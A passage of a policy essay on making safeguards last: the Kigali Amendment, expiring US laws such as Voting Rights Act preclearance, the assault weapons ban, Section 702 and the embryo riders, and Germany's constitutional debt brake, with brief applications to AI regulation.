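The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires industrialised countries to cut production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries to cut them by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, including the United States, China and India.

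Funding has become a weak point of the protocol. The expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million. The United States argued repeatedly in talks in 2025 that this was too high and that the fund would probably approve little more than half of it, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports. The unspent $335 million gives that argument some support. But the new budget is little more than half of the panel's low estimate, and if the panel is right, some countries may fall behind schedule.

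The United States has delayed some of its domestic HFC rules but kept the main limit. In May 2026 the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years before their new equipment must meet the strictest standards. Until 2032, new supermarket systems may use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, instead of 150 or 300 times, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) calls the old deadlines unrealistic and says the change makes cheaper refrigerants available. The agency expects savings of $976 million by 2050.

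The supply of HFCs must still shrink, because Congress wrote the overall phase-down into the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020. Chemnick says the law won unusual support from both parties because makers of alternative coolants are spread across the country. According to HARDI (2026), a trade association for equipment distributors, the EPA itself projects that refrigerant prices will be 12% to 24% higher by 2029 as supply falls and demand rises. HARDI and two contractors' associations have sued to overturn the supermarket delay, as have Massachusetts and 17 other states.

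Companies that profit from the HFC phase-down failed to prevent the delay because grocers wanted it and the administration supported them. So far, though, the damage is much smaller than with the endangerment finding, because Congress explicitly told the EPA to cut HFCs. Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, reports that the Supreme Court also declined in June 2026 to hear a challenge to the EPA's implementation of the 2020 law.

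### Conditions to check against another problem

Anyone proposing a similar treaty, including one of the proposed international limits on AI, could ask how many of these conditions hold:

- The firms that lose the old product can make money from a replacement, or could develop one before the deadline.
- The most powerful countries gain from acting even if others are slow to follow.
- Production is concentrated enough to count, and outsiders can detect cheating without the violator's help.
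- Staying outside the agreement costs a country something it values, such as access to large markets.
- Countries that would find compliance expensive receive enough money and time to make joining worthwhile.
- Members can tighten the rules as the evidence changes, without a new round of ratification, and can loosen them only with broad agreement.
- A violation that lasts several years does limited harm. The world could absorb five years of illegal CFC-11, but patient correction would be a poor safeguard against a danger that needs only one lapse.

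## US laws that expire unless Congress renews them

Some American laws end on a set date unless Congress votes to renew them. Congress renewed the strictest part of the Voting Rights Act four times before the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 and has not returned. A foreign surveillance power called Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continues. Two restrictions on work with human embryos last only a year at a time, and Congress has kept renewing them.

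| Law | How often it needs renewal | What happens if the vote fails | Bill that carries it | Who loses from a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal approval of voting rules | After 5 years at first, later 25 | Places with a history of discrimination can change their rules freely | Its own | Mainly minority voters in those places |
| Assault weapons ban | Once, after 10 years | Makers can sell the weapons again | None that had to pass | Future victims of shootings |
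| Section 702 | Every 2 to 6 years until 2026 | Surveillance continues until the latest court order expires | Usually its own | Intelligence agencies and the president |
| Embryo restrictions | Every year | The restriction ends, along with much of the money it governs | Annual spending acts | People who object to the research, and any children harmed by gene editing |

### Federal approval of voting rules

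From 1965, some states and counties needed federal permission to change any voting rule, even the location of a polling place. Under this system, known as preclearance, they had to show the Attorney General or a federal court that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of restricting the vote because of race. The coverage formula applied to places that had used a literacy test or similar device in 1964 and had registration or turnout below 50% in that year's presidential election.

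Congress intended preclearance to last five years. It renewed the requirement for another five in 1970, for seven in 1975, and for 25 in both 1982 and 2006. The first two renewals added figures from 1968 and 1972 to the formula, which extended coverage to parts of California and New York and then to all of Texas, Arizona and Alaska. The last two did not change the formula. Preclearance was therefore due to last until 2031, with coverage based on data from elections held between 1964 and 1972.

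Keeping the old formula made the 2006 renewal easier to pass, because a new one would have forced members to argue about whose state belonged on the list. The renewal passed the House by 390 votes to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0. One amendment would have based the formula on the three most recent presidential elections. Supporters of the Act feared that this would end coverage of the places that most needed oversight, and the amendment lost by 318 votes to 96.

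In 2009 the Supreme Court warned that the Voting Rights Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs". Eight justices joined that opinion. Congress had four years to respond and did not change the Act's coverage formula.

In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. In the ruling, as published on FindLaw, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that voting discrimination still existed but argued that the formula no longer identified where. In Mississippi, Black voter registration had risen from 6.7% in 1965 to 76.1% in 2004, slightly above the white rate. Federal lawyers had objected to 14.2% of proposed rule changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16% in the decade before the 2006 renewal. Congress had gathered thousands of pages of evidence on more recent discrimination, but Roberts objected that it had then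 re-enacted the old formula without using any of it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the majority was ending preclearance because it had worked. Defenders of preclearance thought objections were rare because states no longer proposed rules they expected to lose. Roberts answered that this reasoning would justify keeping the law forever, since any clean record could count as proof of deterrence. Each side has a point. Any successful safeguard leaves its supporters with little recent harm to cite when it comes up for renewal.

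The Court based its ruling on Congress's failure to revise the formula, but a new formula might only have delayed the end of preclearance. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to strike down preclearance itself. Section 2 of the Act is permanent and applies nationwide, yet a hostile majority on the Court has since narrowed it too. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Court held that challengers to an electoral map must produce evidence supporting a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026).

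### What followed the ruling

*Shelby County* left Congress free to write another formula. The House passed one in 2021 by 219 votes to 212, but the bill could not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, where the 2006 renewal had passed unanimously. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* points out that courts can still impose preclearance on a state or locality they find has discriminated intentionally. This requires someone to win a lawsuit first.

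Lawsuits are slower than preclearance. Within hours of the 2013 ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter ID law that a federal court had blocked under preclearance. North Carolina passed a package of voting restrictions that summer. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 for deliberately targeting Black voters, but the state had already held elections under parts of it.

The best evidence of a wider effect comes from Kevin Morris and Michael Miller, who used nearly a billion voter records to compare formerly covered counties with similar counties elsewhere. They report in the University at Buffalo's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025) that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew nationwide between 2012 and 2022, but twice as fast in the formerly covered counties. It grew most where the Justice Department had once blocked a rule change,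 as one would expect if preclearance had been preventing discrimination. The Brennan Center, where Morris works, estimates that by 2022 the white-Black turnout gap in these areas was about 5 percentage points wider than it would have been with preclearance.

Some earlier studies, which covered fewer elections, found no such effect, and one found signs of higher Black and Hispanic turnout. Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 also drew unusually many Black voters, which distorts comparisons that start from that year, though comparing similar counties should remove most of the distortion. On balance, the ruling probably widened the gap, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

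### The assault weapons ban

The 1994 ban stopped companies from making certain semi-automatic weapons for civilians, along with magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or sell weapons and magazines made before it. The House passed the ban by only two votes, 216 to 214, so it may well have failed without the ten-year limit, which was a concession to doubters.

In 1996 the House, under a new Republican majority, voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban. The Senate never took the bill up, and President Clinton would have vetoed it. Eight years later, opponents could end the ban without the Senate or the president, because it would expire unless Congress renewed it. President George W. Bush had promised to sign a renewal, but House leaders did not hold a vote, and the ban expired on 13 September 2004.

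Senators had voted 52 to 47 that March to attach a renewal to a bill the gun lobby badly wanted, which would protect gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then told its allies to vote against the bill, and it failed 8 to 90. The gun makers could wait, and in 2005 they got their protection without the ban.

The deadline also came too early for a fair test. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, found no clear reduction in gun violence. Assault weapons had been used in only a small share of gun crimes, and so many older magazines remained in circulation that any effect of restricting new ones had yet to appear. Opponents could reasonably argue that ten years had produced little benefit, and supporters could answer that the policy needed longer to work, as policies against slow-onset risks often do.

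Every attempt to restore the ban has failed. The Senate rejected a new version by 60 votes to 40 in 2013. The House passed one by 217 to 213 in 2022, but the Senate did not vote on it. The industry estimates that more than 24 million AR-15-style rifles had entered circulation by 2022, most of them since the ban ended. Their makers and owners are now a large group with something to lose from a new ban.

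### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The program had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Because the law gives the government a power, intelligence officials need it renewed, and the deadline gives privacy campaigners leverage.

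Congress has set a new expiry date every time it has renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act since 2008. It has generally used these renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal lasted only two years.

In April 2026 House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal of surveillance powers, and then an 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. NHPR's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports that Congress instead extended the powers only to 30 April. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that on that day Congress extended them for six more weeks, with the House voting 261 to 111.

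The House had also passed a three-year renewal, but the same bill barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering it, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*. Trump had meanwhile picked Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to back any extension unless Trump withdrew Pulte. The House rejected a last stopgap by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats in voting against it, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

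Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the law allows existing court orders to run their full term, and the special court that oversees the programme had approved another year in March. Companies must therefore keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

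Senator Charles Grassley had warned of "high-stakes litigation" and at least a temporary halt in collection (quoted in Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline. Unless Congress acts by the March deadline, agencies will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

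By early December Congress had not renewed Section 702. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want a renewal before then. Himes expects a "very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. Warner thinks a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms before any renewal, has never felt so close to winning them.

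### The embryo-research riders

A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, often a condition on how an agency may spend its money. Since fiscal year 1996, a rider named after the congressmen Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker has barred the federal health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. The rider does not restrict privately funded research.

The second rider, in force since fiscal 2016, affects private companies too. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for a trial in which someone deliberately creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. It also treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin.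 This effectively bans trials that could produce gene-edited babies, although Congress has never passed a permanent ban.

In May 2019 a House subcommittee left this rider out of its draft spending bill. Some members wanted the FDA to be able to consider mitochondrial replacement, which the rider also blocks. The technique uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on certain severe diseases. But six months earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider in June, before the bill reached the House floor.

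Congress kept both riders in the spending acts for fiscal 2026. The current funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress is expected to pass another stopgap lasting into early 2027, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so both riders would probably continue.

The riders have faced little organised commercial opposition for most of their history, which may partly explain their success. That could change, because by late 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working towards editing embryos. If the second rider lapsed, the FDA could still refuse a trial, but it would have to consider the application.

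### Why expiry helps opponents

Opponents of a permanent law normally need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal it, but any one of the three can block a renewal.

Suppose, for illustration, that the House, the Senate and the president each independently have an 80% chance of supporting a safeguard. Opponents can repeal a permanent law only if all three are against it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. A law that is up for renewal survives only if all three support it, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, so it has a 49% chance of expiring.

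The House, the Senate and the president do not take positions independently, because one party often controls all three. If they always agreed, both laws would face the same 20% risk. An expiry date therefore adds the most risk under divided government, which is when a permanent law is safest.

People may also oppose a renewal without wanting the policy to end. Most Democrats who blocked the last extension of Section 702 were objecting to Pulte. Trump now opposes a renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A deadline gives everyone whose vote is needed a chance to demand something unrelated, and a safeguard with few powerful supporters is vulnerable to such demands.

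A lapse does less harm when something else keeps the policy going. Congress often continues to fund programmes after their legal authorisation has run out, and the Congressional Budget Office counted $516 billion of such spending in fiscal 2024. A prohibition has no equivalent to this continued funding. When the assault weapons ban expired, factories could immediately make the weapons again.

### How a must-pass bill changes the vote

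To remove the embryo riders by voting down a spending act, a legislator would need enough colleagues willing to shut down much of the government. Few would do that over embryo research. Supporters who attach a renewal to a bill that opponents of the renewal need regain most of the advantage that the expiry date took away.

The 2004 gun vote shows where this fails. Gun makers valued the bill protecting them, but they could do without it for a year. The failure of a must-pass bill has to quickly hurt the people who want to block the renewal. Even the annual defence bill may not qualify this year. Jewish Insider reports that some lawmakers fear it could fail for the first time in decades because of disputes over the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion in proposed spending.

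This method also shifts power to the people who draft the bill. The rider on edited embryos nearly disappeared in 2019 because a single subcommittee omitted it, but the full committee restored it. A safeguard that depends on a spending bill needs someone on the committee to defend it every year. The advantage is that legislative staff usually start from last year's text, so an uncontroversial provision tends to stay in unless someone asks to remove it.

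Laws renewed through must-pass bills get less scrutiny. More than two dozen civil liberties groups want Congress to keep Section 702 out of such bills, and Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes one of their lawyers, who calls the plan a betrayal of "the democratic process". A member who supports the defence budget but wants a warrant requirement would get no separate vote on warrants. The embryo riders have the same problem. Congress has renewed the second one about ten times without a full debate on whether it should cover mitochondrial replacement, which the United Kingdom has allowed since 2015.

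### What renewal gives in return

A temporary law is easier to pass because doubters can accept it as a trial. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws suit new and poorly understood risks, since legislators can act early, learn from the results and then decide whether to renew them. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends sunset clauses for AI laws for similar reasons. One draft federal AI bill includes a three-year sunset clause.

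Renewal can also improve a law. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's rules for approving searches of Americans' messages into statute. FBI figures quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) show that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline probably explains only part of the drop, because the number had already halved in 2023, before the new law. The official count may miss some searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records.

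The administration has not published that ruling, although its legal deadline passed in September. Congress may therefore vote on the renewal without the most relevant evidence. Frazier sees this as a general weakness of sunset clauses. Supporters win votes by promising an honest review, but then politics changes or the review leaves out something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. He also warns that firms may put off complying if they expect a law to be short-lived. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar worries that expiring tax breaks let legislators collect campaign donations from the same companies at every renewal.

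After Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, about three dozen states set regular expiry dates for many of their agencies. Several later dropped or suspended the system because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

Thomas Jefferson made the democratic case for renewal in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that no generation may bind the next, so every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that constant expiry would make government unstable, and that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. When a risk develops slowly, fresh consent also leaves out the interests of people not yet born, which Hale calls shadow interests.

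A renewal vote doesn't always reflect current opinion either. Himes and Warner want the outgoing Congress to settle the renewal of Section 702 after voters have elected a new one. Their plan is legal, and they believe a gap in surveillance would be dangerous, but renewals are meant to obtain fresh consent, and the plan would avoid seeking it from the newly elected Congress.

### Getting review without the risk of a lapse

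Congress has sometimes made a temporary rule permanent after seeing it work. The 1965 Voting Rights Act banned literacy tests only in the places its formula covered. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. It had better reasons to keep preclearance temporary, because preclearance was a more drastic intrusion on the states.

Safeguards could also have a grace period like the one in Section 702, whose transition rule gave Congress nine months to renew the law after missing the deadline. If the assault weapons ban had stayed in force for a year after its expiry date, supporters could have campaigned for renewal during the 2004 election and tried again in the next Congress. The extra year would probably not have saved the ban, because Bush's allies kept control of both chambers. A grace period helps most when a renewal fails over something temporary,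 such as the choice of an acting official.

Congress can also require a review of a law without setting an expiry date, so that the law stays in force unless legislators act on the findings. Frazier suggests this for AI laws that have no sunset clause, but the record of such reviews is mixed. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 of their regulations and changed very few. A study of hundreds of reviews completed by 2014 found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. Frazier attributes the difference largely to how seriously each administration took the task. A cursory review might leave a safeguard as outdated as the voting formula, but the safeguard would still be in force when a more careful government took office.

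## Germany's constitutional limit on public debt

Germany limits government borrowing in its constitution, the Basic Law, which parliament can amend only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The limit, known as the debt brake, dates from 2009. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court relied on it to cancel €60 billion of planned borrowing for climate policy. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament exempted much of the defence budget and a €500 billion investment fund from the limit. One week later a new parliament took office, in which opponents could have blocked the change.

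### How the debt brake works

Before 2009 the federal government could generally borrow as much as it invested, with loose exceptions, and its debt kept growing. The governing coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD then agreed on a stricter rule, set out in Articles 109 and 115 of the Basic Law (Müller, 2023). It caps the federal government's structural deficit, meaning its yearly borrowing adjusted for the economic cycle, at 0.35% of gross domestic product (GDP). The government may borrow more in a recession and less in a boom. The cap took full effect in 2016, after a transition (Uebelmesser, 2023, *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*). From 2020 the sixteen states could run no structural deficit.

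The limit is strict. If GDP grows by *g* per cent a year in money terms, that growth shrinks the ratio of debt to GDP by roughly *g* per cent of itself, while a deficit of *d* per cent of GDP adds *d* percentage points. The two effects balance when the ratio reaches *d*/*g*. With 3% growth, a permanent deficit of 0.35% of GDP would eventually bring debt down to about 12% of GDP, well below the 60% that Süddeutsche Zeitung's *15 Experten, drei Empfehlungen* gives as the aim. Recessions and emergencies would add debt along the way, but the margin is still wide.

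After a natural disaster or in another emergency beyond the government's control, the lower house, the Bundestag, can vote to exceed the limit if it also adopts a repayment plan. This takes a majority of all its members, which a governing coalition normally has, whereas changing the rule takes two thirds of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. How strictly the debt brake limits borrowing therefore depends on what the Constitutional Court accepts as an emergency.

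### The pandemic and the 2023 ruling

The Bundestag suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic. The government did not need €60 billion of the borrowing that parliament had authorised for 2021. In February 2022, a new coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the pro-business FDP retroactively amended the 2021 budget to move the unused authorisation into a climate fund.

The coalition also changed the accounting rules so that borrowing by special funds counted in the year the fund received the money. Brussels Signal's *German government on the ropes after devastating budget ruling* (2023) explains that this let the government count the €60 billion only in 2021, when the limit was suspended, although it expected to spend most of the money in 2023 and 2024.

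A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law, and 197 members of the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, asked it to review the Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021. The court declared the act void on 15 November 2023 (press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, 2023). It found that the government had not shown how the climate spending responded to the pandemic, and that the government could not save up emergency borrowing for later years. The court also held that parliament must adopt a supplementary budget before the year ends (*Judgment of 15 November 2023*, 2023).

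This was the court's first decision on the debt brake, and Uebelmesser writes that it surprised many people. The government had to declare an emergency for 2023 after the fact to make that year's budget lawful. In November 2024 the coalition collapsed when the FDP finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused to suspend the limit again.

### The amendment of March 2025

The CDU/CSU won the election of 23 February 2025 after promising in its manifesto to keep the debt brake. Two days later its leader, Friedrich Merz, ruled out reforming it in the near future. According to *Merz und die Schuldenbremse*, a critical commentary, Merz attributes his change of mind to the clash between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House on 28 February, which convinced him that Europe had to do far more for its own defence.

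The CDU/CSU and the SPD did not have two thirds of the seats in the old Bundestag, so they needed the votes of the Greens, who obtained €100 billion for climate policy in return, according to Euronews (2025). On 18 March the Bundestag approved the amendment by 513 votes to 207, with 489 needed. The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary. In the new Bundestag, which first met on 25 March, the same three parties hold 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two thirds.

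The amendment loosened the limit in three ways:

- Defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards it, and this exemption has no ceiling.
- A special fund may borrow €500 billion for infrastructure and climate investment, as Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament adopts reform* describes.
- The states may together run a structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP.

Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports that members of four parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, but the vote went ahead. The vote was lawful because an outgoing Bundestag keeps its full powers until the new one meets. It is harder to defend democratically, because voters had just elected a parliament in which the far-right AfD and the Left Party could have blocked it. But the two parties had different objections. The Left Party opposed rearmament but had long wanted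 to borrow more for public investment. Its 64 members could have given the investment fund a two-thirds majority in the new Bundestag if the CDU/CSU had been willing to negotiate with them.

### Borrowing since the amendment

The 2027 federal budget includes about €560 billion of spending and about €210 billion of new debt, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundestag* (2026). The new debt is roughly twenty times what the debt brake allowed in a normal year before the pandemic. Public debt stood at 63.5% of GDP in July 2026 and is heading towards 80%, according to *Expertenkommission legt zwei Reformmodelle für Schuldenbremse vor*. Under the government's plans, yearly interest payments could rise from about €30 billion in 2026 to €81 billion in 2030.

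The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD asked a commission of 15 politicians and academics to design a permanent reform. The commission finished in July 2026 with three rival proposals. Members close to the CDU/CSU would keep the 0.35% limits for the federal government and the states while debt exceeds 60% of GDP. Members close to the SPD would allow 1.5% in total, more than half of it for investment. Two economists, Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber, would rely more on the European Union's rules and add full employment as a criterion.

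The main dispute is about growth. If GDP grows 3% a year in money terms, a deficit of 1.5% of GDP would bring debt down to about 50% of GDP. With 2% growth, debt would settle at 75%. Supporters of the looser limit expect public investment to raise growth, while opponents do not want to rely on that.

Most of the commission agreed that the defence budget should eventually come back under the debt brake. The federal government would then have to give up more than €100 billion of borrowing a year, when its annual tax revenue is just over €400 billion. No proposal for doing so came near the support of two thirds of the commission. Any amendment would also need votes from the AfD or the Left Party to pass, so the two-thirds rule that used to protect the limit now makes the exemptions hard to remove.

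The AfD's co-leader, Tino Chrupalla, wants to challenge the 2027 budget in court. A challenge from within the Bundestag needs the support of 158 members, and his party won 152 seats. In 2021 the largest opposition party had enough seats to bring a case alone, but that party now leads the government.

### What the two-thirds rule achieved

The debt brake constrained governments less often than its reputation suggests. The Bundestag suspended it for four of the nine years from 2016 to 2024. From 2016 to 2019 it hardly mattered, because low interest rates and rising tax revenue helped the federal government balance its budget anyway. Germany has less debt than most rich countries, but the rule is only partly responsible.

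The €60 billion transfer is better evidence that entrenchment had an effect. All three governing parties wanted it, and they had the votes to pass it. If the debt brake had been an ordinary law, they could have written an exception. In the United States, Congress used an ordinary law in 2011 to cap its discretionary spending for ten years, and later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018 (Doran 2018, *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*).

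Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful majorities follow constitutional rules that they could override. German governments probably obey the constitutional court partly because every party expects to be in opposition at some point and will then want the government to respect the court.

Entrenchment also encouraged governments to look for ways around the rule. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, give the example of a law against bicycles in a park. Legislators who cannot repeal it could reclassify newer bicycles as "shmicycles", or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. The climate fund was a similar workaround. The court stopped it, but other special funds are lawful because two thirds of each chamber voted for them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the governing parties and the CDU/CSU amended the Basic Law to create a €100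 billion fund for the armed forces, outside the debt brake.

Parties that usually oppose each other thus loosened the limit twice in three years, each time because they wanted the same thing, as Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts. The CDU/CSU enforced the debt brake while in opposition and loosened it when it was about to govern and needed the money.

*Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes a scale of constitutional entrenchment, from provisional to permanent. The Basic Law protects a few principles, such as human dignity, from any amendment. The debt brake is less entrenched because parliament can amend it, and parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times.

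### May one majority bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson's proposal that laws should expire after 19 years grew out of an argument about debt. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy its produce but may not burden it for those who come after. If a man could leave debts on his land when he died, he could use up the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson applied the same reasoning to nations. He calculated from French mortality figures that half the adults alive on any day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so after about 19 years the majority that had agreed to a debt or a law would no longer exist.

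Jefferson wanted France to write this limit on borrowing into its new constitution. He would probably have liked the idea of a debt brake, but by his calculation one adopted in 2009 would expire in 2028, or somewhat later with modern lifespans. He didn't think the power to repeal laws made expiry dates unnecessary, because factions, bribery and procedural checks stop majorities from getting their way. His objection applies more strongly to the debt brake, since repealing it takes a two-thirds vote.

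In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He asked only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits. The debt brake was crude by that standard, because it treated borrowing for a railway like borrowing for pensions. Madison also pointed out that majority rule is itself a convention, and that a constitution may require a larger share of the votes.

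Posner and Vermeule go much further. They argue that an ordinary majority in the US Congress should be able to pass a law that a later majority cannot repeal. Legislators who want to keep bicycles out of a park, they write, could require a two-thirds vote to readmit them, or could replace the smooth paths with gravel that a later majority would have to pay to repave, and nobody calls the gravel undemocratic. They add that lenders may charge a government less if repudiating its debts required a supermajority, and that entrenchment lets legislators settle a dispute and move on. They answer the fear that a reckless majority would entrench something terrible by arguing that such a majority could already abolish the army or give away the treasury.

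The comparison with gravel leaves out who makes the decision. A later majority can repave the paths as soon as it thinks bicycles are worth the cost. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of the members can block a change, however much the majority wants it.

Doran also cites Julian Eule's argument that entrenchment stops the people who know most about society's current needs from acting. Doran thinks neither the critics nor the defenders of entrenchment are right in general, because commitment is valuable when a government sells bonds, while flexibility is valuable in national security. The debt brake reassured lenders, but it also restricted military spending as the threat from Russia grew.

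Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) offer a compromise in *Symmetric Entrenchment*. They presume that entrenchment is desirable only if a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal, because the stricter requirement for passing it should improve the law and make up for the danger of keeping it. The debt brake meets this test, whereas a law that passed with 51% and needed 67% for repeal would fail it. The 2025 amendment also meets the test, which reveals a gap, since the test covers the size of the majority but not how recently the legislators were elected.

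Levinson and Sachs doubt that formal rules deserve so much more suspicion than political facts that are just as hard to change. Germany's defence exemption now has both formal and political protection. The formal protection is at least clearer, since opponents know they need two-thirds of the votes to remove it. Even without that rule, a government that wanted to end the exemption would have to find more than €100 billion a year and face the soldiers, arms makers and regions that had come to depend on it.

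### Whether people not yet born justify the limit

Defenders of the debt brake usually argue that future taxpayers have no vote on the debts they will inherit. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, argues that moderate debt contributes to fairness between generations and provides a reserve for the next crisis. The FRFG, a German foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, gave the 2023 ruling a prize (FRFG, 2025).

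This defence answers part of the democratic objection. Debt binds later voters too, so a majority that borrows freely cannot easily complain that a limit on borrowing restricts democracy. But future generations also inherit the climate, the railways and the country's security, so a rule that counts only debt can harm the people it is meant to protect. The ruling that protected them from €60 billion of debt took the same sum away from climate policy. In 2021 the same court had ordered the government to strengthen its climate law, because putting off emission cuts would restrict people's freedom later. Waldhoff's *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom* applies a similar idea to debt.

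A supermajority rule gives a third of today's legislators a veto, which they may use for reasons that have nothing to do with later generations. It gives future people no vote, and it will eventually bind them too. A German born in 2000 was nine when parliament adopted the debt brake and, as an adult, could change it only with the support of two thirds of both chambers.

The case for binding later governments is strongest when they could not repair the harm themselves. It is weaker for moderate public debt than for a lost forest or a warmer climate, because a later government can raise taxes, cut spending or let growth reduce the burden. The case is stronger for debt high enough to set off a financial crisis, but Germany was far from that point in 2009.

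### What a mistaken rule costs

Many German economists came to think the limit was too tight. According to taz's *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*, it kept debt low, but the state invested too little to maintain what economic growth depends on, and the rail network is visibly decaying. Neglected track burdens later generations, as debt does, but it does not appear in the debt figures.

It is uncertain how much of this neglect the debt brake caused. In the years of balanced budgets, governments could have borrowed a little more for investment but chose not to. Not all the money borrowed since 2025 has become new investment. *Merz und die Schuldenbremse* reports that the ifo economic research institute found that more than half of what the infrastructure fund borrowed in the first half of 2026 did not add to federal investment, mainly because the government invested less from its regular budget.

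The two-thirds rule also affected how the parties corrected the limit. While no reform could pass, they didn't have to agree on a better limit. Then, in the few weeks when they still held the votes, they put open-ended exemptions into the constitution before they had a plan for ending them. If legislators could have adjusted the limit in small steps, as the members of the Montreal Protocol adjust theirs, they might have avoided both the years of rigidity and the sudden loosening. The danger of this pattern is greater for rules about something that changes as fast as AI.

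## Independent bodies meant to protect the future

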